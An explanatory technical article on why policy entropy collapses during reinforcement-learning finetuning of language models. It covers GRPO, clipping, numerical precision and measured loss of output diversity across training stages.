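# Entropy Collapse During RL Finetuning of Language Models and the Behaviours It Locks In or Out

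## What is policy entropy, and what does it mean for it to collapse?

Entropy collapse is a large fall in the randomness of a language model's output during finetuning by reinforcement learning (RL). In this training, the model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model usually becomes more accurate, but it also tends to answer a repeated question in much the same way each time, and it stops producing kinds of answer it used to give occasionally. In RL, a "policy" is whatever maps a situation to probabilities over actions. Here the policy is the language model itself, and policy entropy measures how widely it spreads its probabilities.

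A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out:

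$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, T its length in tokens and θ the model's weights. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. A 500-token answer in which every token had probability 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so even a fairly predictable model almost never writes the same long text twice. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" before the softmax sharpens the distribution if the temperature is below 1 and flattens it if it is above 1, without changing the weights.

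### One step of RL finetuning

RL finetuning starts with a model that can already write, either a purely pretrained one or one that has also learned to follow instructions. For each prompt in a batch, the policy generates several complete answers, known as rollouts, which are then scored. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each rollout, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on code, and usually returns 1 or 0. A mathematics verifier typically checks only the final answer, so a score of 1 does not show that the reasoning was sound. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) builds this limitation into its definitions.

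A raw score means little until one knows what was normal for that prompt. The third part of the step therefore converts scores into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes as the default algorithm for many reasoning models, takes the baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt. With rewards r₁ to r_G for a group of G rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

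$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

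Last comes the update. For each token of each rollout, the algorithm computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely, and multiplies it by the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

A positive advantage makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative one makes it less probable. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one. According to Lambert, engineers commonly take one to four of these gradient steps on a batch before sampling again. Clipping limits the damage from reusing old samples. It stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has moved more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, in that direction. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and RL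 can reinforce or suppress only what appears in them.

### Entropy of a token, entropy of an answer

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a single position. If the next-token distribution gives probability p_j to token j of a vocabulary of V tokens, then

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose only three tokens are possible. For the spread-out distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.09 nats, just below the maximum for three options, which is log 3, or 1.10. For the peaked distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it is 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.11 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the effective number of options, which is 2.97 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. As *ARES* (2025) notes, entropy is a property of the distribution,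 not of the token sampled from it. A model can therefore be very uncertain and still sample its most likely token.

What training systems log as "policy entropy" is an average of these values, over all positions in an answer and over all answers in a batch. The name invites a misreading, because one could just as well mean the entropy of the distribution over whole answers:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} q_y \log q_y, \qquad q_y = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

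Sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer, but the logged figure is divided by length. Two policies with the same average token entropy can differ tenfold in sequence entropy because one writes answers ten times as long.

Neither sequence entropy nor average token entropy counts strategies. A policy might solve a quadratic equation either by factoring or by the standard formula, choosing between them at one token with even odds and writing the other 499 tokens with certainty. Its sequence entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and its average token entropy is 0.0014 nats. A second policy might always use the formula but vary its wording slightly, with 0.1 nats at each of 500 tokens. A training dashboard would show about seventy times as much entropy for the second policy, even though it has only one solution mode (a group of correct answers that share a core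 strategy) and the first has two. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of token-level predictions from the diversity of generated outputs for a related reason, and finds that supervised and reward-based finetuning affect the two differently.

Wrong answers complicate the reading further. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, object that sequence entropy treats correct and incorrect answers alike, although there are vastly more ways to be wrong, so a high value may reflect little more than a wide assortment of errors. Yu and colleagues make the ambiguity exact. Let R be the verifier's verdict, with probability p₊ of success and p₋ of failure. Then

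$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p_+ H(Y \mid R{=}1, x) + p_- H(Y \mid R{=}0, x)$$

The first term is uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. The second is variety among right answers, and the third is variety among wrong ones. A fall in the total can come from any of them, and it is harmless if the policy has lost only variety among wrong answers. Variety among right answers splits again into variety of strategy and variety of wording, and Yu and colleagues reserve the term "correct-solution mode collapse" for a substantial loss of variety of strategy. They measure it by the effective number of modes, computed from the mode probabilities in the same way as the effective number of tokens above. Two equally likely strategies count as 2 modes, while two with probabilities of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

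### Distance between two policies

Entropy describes one distribution. To compare two, for instance the policy before and after training, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{j} P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}$$

KL divergence measures how much more probable P makes an outcome than Q does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With the peaked three-token distribution as P and the spread-out one as Q, it is 0.81 nats. Swapping them gives 1.68 nats, because the spread-out distribution often produces tokens to which the peaked one assigns very low probability.

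Many RL runs include a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of the run. This divergence can be large even when entropy has not changed. If a policy moves from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), its most likely option changes but its entropy stays the same, while the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old is 4.4 nats.

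### What counts as a collapse

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description of entropy collapse. They ran RL on eleven pretrained base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, using mathematics and programming problems with verifiable answers and no KL penalty by default. Average token entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 per cent, so the remaining two-thirds of training added little. Collapse also occurs in small projects. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, reports a search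 agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

No agreed threshold separates a collapse from an ordinary decline in entropy. Some decline is desirable, because a policy that has learned which answers are right should be more confident in them. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training agents for long research tasks, proposes a sensible criterion that considers entropy and reward together. A policy is converging if its entropy falls while its reward keeps rising, but the collapse is premature if entropy keeps falling after reward has stalled below the level the policy could still reach. In the paper's runs with premature collapse, further updates achieved little and the agent repeated a narrow set of research behaviours. Because nobody knows the reachable level in advance, a plateau at the true ceiling looks the same during training as one caused by lost variety. From here on, "entropy collapse" means a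 large fall in entropy that leaves the policy almost deterministic, whether or not the fall does harm.

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a collapsed policy can in principle still produce every answer it could before. But some answers become so rare that they no longer appear in any practical number of samples.

Before RLVR became common, researchers had already reported that models' outputs varied less after preference training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that an RLHF model's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than those of a model trained only with supervised finetuning. A measure of logical disagreement showed no clear difference, and neither did their initial tests on instruction following.

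### Counting successes over many samples

Entropy says how spread out the answers are and nothing about whether the spread is any use. For that, researchers mostly turn to pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and checking them gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

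$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 possible selections, 56 of them without a correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. The proper estimator has conditions of its own. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two, that the n samples be independent draws from the model and that n be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100.

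Which of two models has the higher pass@k can depend on k. For example, if there are 100 problems, model A might solve 50 of them on every attempt and never solve the other 50, while model B has a 5 per cent chance per attempt on each of 95 problems and no chance on the remaining 5. Model A's pass@k is then 50 per cent for every k, and model B's is 0.95 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

| Samples per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
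|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.75% |
| 10 | 50% | 38.1% |
| 15 | 50% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 94.4% |

A is the better choice for anyone who wants one answer, because it is more than ten times as accurate. Given a hundred attempts and a way to recognise a correct one, B solves nearly twice as many problems, overtaking A at the fifteenth sample. B is therefore said to have greater coverage at k = 100. But pass@k does not measure how many strategies a model uses. As Fu and colleagues point out, it depends on accuracy per sample as well as on variety. A would score the same whether it solved each of its 50 problems by one method or by ten.

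Early results showed that repeated attempts are useful in practice. The main model that Chen and colleagues tested, a version of OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8 per cent of 164 programming problems with one sample and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. For one of their smaller models, the best sampling temperature rose from 0.2 for a single sample to 0.8 for a hundred, which they attributed to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures.

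Further training also depends on variety. Suppose we train both models with GRPO on the same 100 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Each of A's groups is either all correct or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's reward cannot change the model. B is much weaker, but on the 95 problems it sometimes solves, about a third of its groups (1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent) contain at least one success for the algorithm to reinforce.

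The same arithmetic applies if developers decide after training that they want to restore a behaviour, or penalise one they had overlooked. RL can reward or penalise a behaviour only when it occurs in a rollout. If its probability has dropped to one in a million, then with eight rollouts per prompt, developers can expect to see it about once in 125,000 prompts.

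## Why does reinforcement learning lower entropy?

Entropy falls in most runs because of how each update moves probability between tokens. The objective itself does not favor low entropy when the verifier checks only the final answer. Every correct solution then gets the same reward, so a policy that alternates between two sound methods scores as well as one that always uses the same method. Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a short derivation, adapted from one by Jiacai Liu, that needs little more than the definition of softmax.

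### From logits to entropy

Consider a single context, and write π(a) for the probability of token a and z_a for its logit. Under softmax, log π(a) equals z_a minus the logarithm of a sum over all tokens. If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz_a, the logarithm of that sum changes by the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. Hence

$$\Delta \log \pi(a) \approx \Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}, \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\Delta z_b$$

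A token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average, so a token whose logit rises by less becomes less probable.

Entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), and to first order it changes by −Σ Δπ(a)(log π(a) + 1). Probabilities always sum to one, so the changes Δπ(a) sum to zero and the "+1" drops out. Each Δπ(a) is π(a) times the change in log π(a), which gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}\right)\log \pi(a) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\right)$$

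A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the logits of already probable tokens, and rises when it mostly raises those of improbable ones.

So far this holds for any training method. RL enters through the logit changes. Averaged over the tokens the policy might sample, the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to one logit is

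$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \sum_b \pi(b)A(b)\left(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)\right) = \pi(a)A(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)A(b)$$

where A(a) is the advantage of token a. If the baseline is the policy's own average reward, the advantages average to zero and the last sum vanishes. With learning rate η, the logit change is then η π(a) A(a), and

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\ \mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\right)$$

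The factor π(a) appears because the policy samples a probable token more often, so that token's advantage enters the update more often.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each a single token. The model samples A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.3. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B have an advantage of +0.3 and C has −0.7.

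| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Logit change | Change in probability | Contribution to entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.18η | +0.079η | −0.042η |
| B (correct) | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.03η | −0.002η | +0.004η |
| C (wrong) | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21η | −0.077η | −0.019η |

Entropy falls by about 0.057η. A gains probability relative to B, even though both are correct and have the same advantage, because the policy samples A six times as often. B loses a little probability because its logit rises by only 0.03η, less than the average rise of 0.048η. Repeating the update widens the gap between A and B as long as the policy still samples C. Once every rollout is correct, the reward no longer moves probability between A and B.

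If only B is correct, the average reward is 0.1 and the advantages are −0.1, +0.9 and −0.1. The logit changes are then −0.06η, +0.09η and −0.03η, so the covariance is negative and entropy rises by about 0.024η. The rise is temporary, because once B is the most probable answer, continuing to reward it lowers entropy.

The last column of the table uses a result from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. If an update raises the logit of one token by ε and leaves the others alone, entropy changes by

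$$\Delta H \approx -\,\varepsilon\, \pi(a)\left(H + \log \pi(a)\right)$$

Raising an option's logit lowers entropy if the option's probability is above e^(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of options, and increases entropy if it is below. In the example H is 0.90 nats, so the threshold is 0.41. A is above the threshold and B is below it. Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalising C, which is also below the threshold, lowers entropy. This accounts for a third of the total fall and does no obvious harm, since it removes a wrong answer.

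A's gain on B is less welcome, and it depends on the factor π(a). Cui and colleagues also treat natural policy gradient, a variant that developers rarely use for language models because it takes a lot of computation. With this method, the logit change is η times the advantage. The logits of both correct answers would then rise by 0.3η, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at six to one. Entropy would still fall, by 0.092η, because C loses probability. A fall in entropy therefore does not by itself mean that the policy has begun to favour one correct answer over another.

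### From a lookup table to a network

Cui and colleagues assume a "tabular" policy, in which each pair of context and token has its own logit, which can be adjusted independently. A language model instead computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update that favours one token in one context also changes the logits for other tokens and other contexts.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. For an update computed in a given context with learning rate α, they show that

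$$\Delta H \approx -\,\alpha\ \mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\left[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\right]$$

Here L(a′) is the log-probability of token a′ minus the average log-probability, and u(a) is the gradient of log π(a) with respect to all the weights. The product u(a)ᵀu(a′) measures how much an update that raises the log-probability of a also raises that of a′. If two tokens have similar gradients, rewarding one makes the other more likely too, and the effect on entropy depends on how probable both were. If the gradients of different tokens are at right angles and have the same length, the expression reduces to the covariance formula, up to a constant.

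The general version is still an approximation for small steps, and it covers only the update computed in the context itself, not the effects of updates from other contexts in the batch. Average token entropy can also change because the policy visits different contexts, for example by writing longer answers with more routine text. Cui and colleagues leave out this effect by holding the mix of contexts fixed.

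Measurements suggest that the simple formula captures the main effect. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with strictly on-policy GRPO, which makes one update per batch of fresh rollouts. They calculated the covariance for each prompt, treating a whole answer as one action. The covariance was large and positive early on, when entropy fell fastest, and later settled at a lower level without becoming negative. This comparison shows that the two curves are similar but doesn't test exact values. Still, the similarity would be unlikely if the formula were wrong.

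The covariance is also very unevenly distributed across tokens. In the first training step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent. A tiny share of tokens therefore accounts for much of the downward pressure on entropy.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

The sign of the covariance depends on whether the policy's more probable answers tend to be correct. Petrenko and colleagues argue that a good pretrained model is already calibrated to many reasonable rewards, meaning that its more probable answers are more often correct. Rewarding correct answers then mostly means rewarding probable ones. Cui and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the covariance was higher for easy prompts, where the model's confidence was well founded, than for hard ones.

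Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined calibration in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained for mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. Before RL, the model generally assigned higher per-token probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher but the gap between them was smaller, so the model's confidence was a weaker indicator of whether it was right. The smaller gap may be one reason the covariance shrinks during training.

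Jin and colleagues also tested positive and negative advantages separately. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. Ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch reached 0.018. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. Most sampled tokens are ones to which the policy already assigns high probability, so a positive advantage usually concentrates the distribution and a negative one usually spreads it out. However, penalising an improbable token also lowers entropy, as answer C illustrates.

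*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model and added up the estimated effects of all tokens on entropy at each step. Many tokens raised entropy, but during the first 50 steps their combined effect was far smaller than that of the tokens that lowered it. The sum then approached zero as entropy levelled off near its minimum.

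### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy against entropy for the eleven-model runs described earlier and found that a simple curve fitted every run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. Since e^H is roughly the effective number of options per token, the formula implies that accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. The number reaches its minimum of one at zero entropy, where accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 1, a policy with an entropy of 0.4 nats would score 25 per cent and could never exceed 50 per cent.

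By fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve's constants hardly differed between three RL algorithms, but they varied smoothly with model size and depended on the training data. They interpret the curve as showing that the policy gains reward by using up its entropy until none is left.

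The forecasts are useful, but the curve is weak evidence that accuracy rises because entropy falls. Without entropy control, entropy falls and accuracy rises, quickly at first and then slowly. A smooth curve with two free constants will fit these trends well whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues warn that the relationship is not universal, since other researchers saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or off-policy training data. They link the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to an intrinsic limit of RL. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, kept entropy higher and improved accuracy, and the researchers found no relationship between performance and the level of entropy they maintained.

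Jin and colleagues tested the supposed trade of entropy for accuracy more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with an entropy of 0.37, and added an entropy bonus whenever it dropped below that value. The final entropy was 0.31, about seventeen times the level under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 per cent with the bonus and 45.0 per cent without it.

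The results differed outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model with the bonus scored 6.3 per cent and the collapsed one 12.4 per cent. Across Jin and colleagues' models, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. On the mathematics benchmarks it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. If models generally gained accuracy by losing entropy, all of these correlations would be strongly negative. The law is best read as a description of how a certain kind of run unfolds without measures to preserve entropy, and its ceiling as a forecast for such runs.

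### Reused rollouts and narrow data

How fast entropy falls depends partly on how many updates the policy takes on each batch of rollouts. After the first update, the remaining rollouts are "off-policy", because a slightly older version of the policy produced them. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch, and final entropy was 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 respectively. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one percentage point. When they raised the upper clipping limit enough for entropy to increase, extra updates made it increase faster. Extra updates therefore amplify whichever trend is already there. However, four updates per batch also mean four times as many training steps for the same number of rollouts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of older data from the effect of more training.

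Entropy can collapse even when rollouts are not reused. Xu and colleagues compared GRPO with eight updates per batch to GRPO with one, which is strictly on-policy. In both cases, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. The on-policy runs used a learning rate 2.83 times as high, which partly offsets their smaller number of updates, but they always trained on fresh rollouts.

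Petrenko and colleagues observed a clearer difference when they trained Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. They compared GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that uses each batch for a single update and scores every rollout against the average of the others. At the best checkpoint, entropy had fallen 64 per cent from its initial value under GRPO and risen 4 per cent under RLOO. With the older Qwen2.5-32B, the pattern reversed, and entropy collapsed quickly under RLOO but not under LOOP, a close relative of GRPO. The starting model evidently matters at least as much as the algorithm, as we would expect if the sign of the covariance depends on what the model is already confident about.

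Training on a narrow set of prompts also speeds up the fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues trained models on their full set of 17,000 problems and on smaller subsets, drawn either at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set. With 2,538 problems, it was 0.104 for the random subset and 0.087 for the clustered one. With 616 problems, it was 0.029 for the random subset and 0.024 for the clustered one. The order was reversed at 5,031 problems, so there is only weak evidence that similarity matters at a given size. The effect of size is clearer, particularly for the smallest subsets. A model can collapse when trained on very few problems and still do well on average. The model trained on 616 clustered problems scored 45.1 per cent in mathematics, compared with 44.1 per cent for the one trained on the full set.

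### Clipping

With the usual clipping limits of 20 per cent, the algorithm stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it falls below 0.8 times its old value. These limits do not affect all tokens equally. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The upper limit therefore never restrains tokens that start above about 0.83.

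The upper clipping limit thus restricts updates that would raise entropy by making improbable tokens more likely. The lower limit preserves entropy by keeping improbable tokens from becoming even less likely. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the effect of the updates that clipping blocked. Most updates blocked at the upper limit would have raised entropy, and most blocked at the lower limit would have reduced it.

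In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with random rewards, which don't depend on what the policy wrote, to separate the effect of clipping from that of the reward. Wang and colleagues' analysis implies that with fresh rollouts, updates from such rewards cancel out on average and leave entropy unchanged to first order. Any steady trend must then come from something else in the algorithm.

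With both limits at 20 per cent, entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, even though there was nothing to learn. Tightening the lower limit or loosening the upper one raised entropy, and the opposite changes lowered it. Park and colleagues attribute the direction of the bias to the shape of a language model's output distributions, which usually have one dominant token. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78 per cent of contexts before RL and in 92 per cent after 360 steps. Entropy stayed roughly constant when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialised model, whose output distributions are almost uniform.

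Their proofs rely on the tabular assumption, so they also tested a real network with AdamW, the standard optimiser, this time using genuine rewards. They copied the model after one update, then made the second update with neither limit, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016, and the two together lowered it by about 0.0009.

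Clipping explains only part of the fall in entropy. Training with only the lower clipping limit raised entropy when rewards were random but lowered it when they were genuine. The reward signal therefore lowers entropy by itself, and symmetric clipping lowers it further.

Jin and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much the limits matter over a full run:

| Clipping limits (probability ratio) | Final entropy | Average accuracy in mathematics |
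|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 1.20 (default) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.80 and 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 0.72 and 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.88 and 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| None | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Raising the upper limit from 1.20 to 1.28, known as clip-higher, left the model with about thirty times as much entropy. Removing both limits left it with nearly four times as much. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that the upper limit has the stronger effect when the two are symmetric. Accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across all five settings.

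### Rounding errors

Because this setting has so much influence, small errors in the ratio it acts on matter. Most training software stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that common software rounds the model's outputs to this format before calculating the probability ratio. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6, and nearby bfloat16 values are 0.03 apart. Rounding both the old and new log-probabilities can therefore shift the ratio by up to about 3 per cent.

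Even when errors in a logarithm average out to zero, they make its exponential too high on average, because the exponential function curves upwards. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the calculated ratio has this bias. Rewarded tokens therefore reach the upper limit too soon and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both effects tend to lower entropy. In their measurements, rounding made the algorithm clip more tokens at the upper limit and fewer at the lower one.

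However, the bias predicted by their formula is only about 0.008 per cent for the token in the example, and rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1 per cent of tokens. They suggest that a few pivotal tokens have a disproportionate effect, which would fit the uneven distribution that Cui and colleagues found. The formula alone does not show that such a small bias could alter a whole run.

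The training runs are stronger evidence. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose upper clipping limit is 1.28. Entropy collapsed, although this limit should in theory protect it. When they kept the outputs in full precision and switched training from bfloat16 to float16, which has three more bits of precision, entropy rose rapidly on average over three runs. The switch to float16 also reduced discrepancies between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights, so the two changes may have fixed more than biased clipping.

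Petrenko and colleagues conclude that some collapses in the literature may have been artefacts of numerical precision rather than properties of the algorithms. This is a serious possibility for any run that combined bfloat16 with clipping, particularly if its clipping limits should have preserved entropy. But numerical precision cannot explain every collapse. Xu and colleagues' strictly on-policy runs collapsed even though clipping never took effect, because the ratio is always one when there is one update per batch. And in the AppWorld series where DAPO raised entropy by 40 per cent, GRPO with symmetric limits still lowered it by 64 per cent.

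## How much variety is lost, and is the loss always harmful?

A model that enters RL may already have lost most of its variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through Olmo 3, whose developers released the weights from every stage of training. They compared a pretrained base model with 7 billion parameters and twelve models descended from it.

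### Three routes from one base model

Think models reason at length before they answer. Their developers first finetuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without sampling rollouts, and finally RLVR, using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same stages, but their supervised examples came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning. The developers made the RL-Zero models by applying RL straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

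Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from school arithmetic to story writing, and compared only the final answers, without any reasoning. Their main measure is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers, with each answer converted to a vector that represents its meaning. A score of 0 means all 16 answers are equivalent. They also counted distinct word sequences, used a classifier to detect contradictions between answers, and computed a Vendi score, the effective number of dissimilar answers.

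The table shows how the main measure changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised finetuning | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL was not the main cause of the loss in the Think or Instruct models. It restored a little variety in the Think model and accounts for 5 of the 66 points lost in the Instruct model. The effective number of dissimilar answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models, mostly before RL. Some tasks were exceptions to these averages. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, RL removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity from the Instruct model, after DPO had restored 21 per cent.

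The Instruct figure for supervised finetuning needs careful interpretation because the developers started from the finetuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had lost 62 per cent of its variety, and further finetuning reduced the loss to 38 per cent, so supervised training can restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data. This is plausible, but retraining a model that has lost variety on any new data might have had some of the same effect.

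The amount of variety each training stage removes can also differ between model families. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the RLHF model was much less varied than the model with only supervised finetuning. The Olmo results suggest a reason, since DPO removed little variety from the Think models, which had already narrowed, and a lot from the Instruct models, which still had variety to lose.

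There are two reasons not to conclude that RL is harmless. First, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning, which is most of the text that RL acts on in a reasoning model, so they could have missed a narrowing of solution paths. Second, the RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of their diversity partly because most of them changed little. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56 per cent of problems correctly at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50 and 61 per cent, and the finished Think model 93 per cent.

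One RL-Zero model did change a great deal after longer training on code. It solved 66.5 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt, compared with 1.6 per cent for the base model. The average distance between its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the average distance between its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The comparison of correct programs is rough because the base model solved so few problems.

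### Switching off the reasoning

A Think model might give uniform answers because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, which made the model answer immediately. Accuracy dropped by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task, and that training had built the loss of diversity into the weights.

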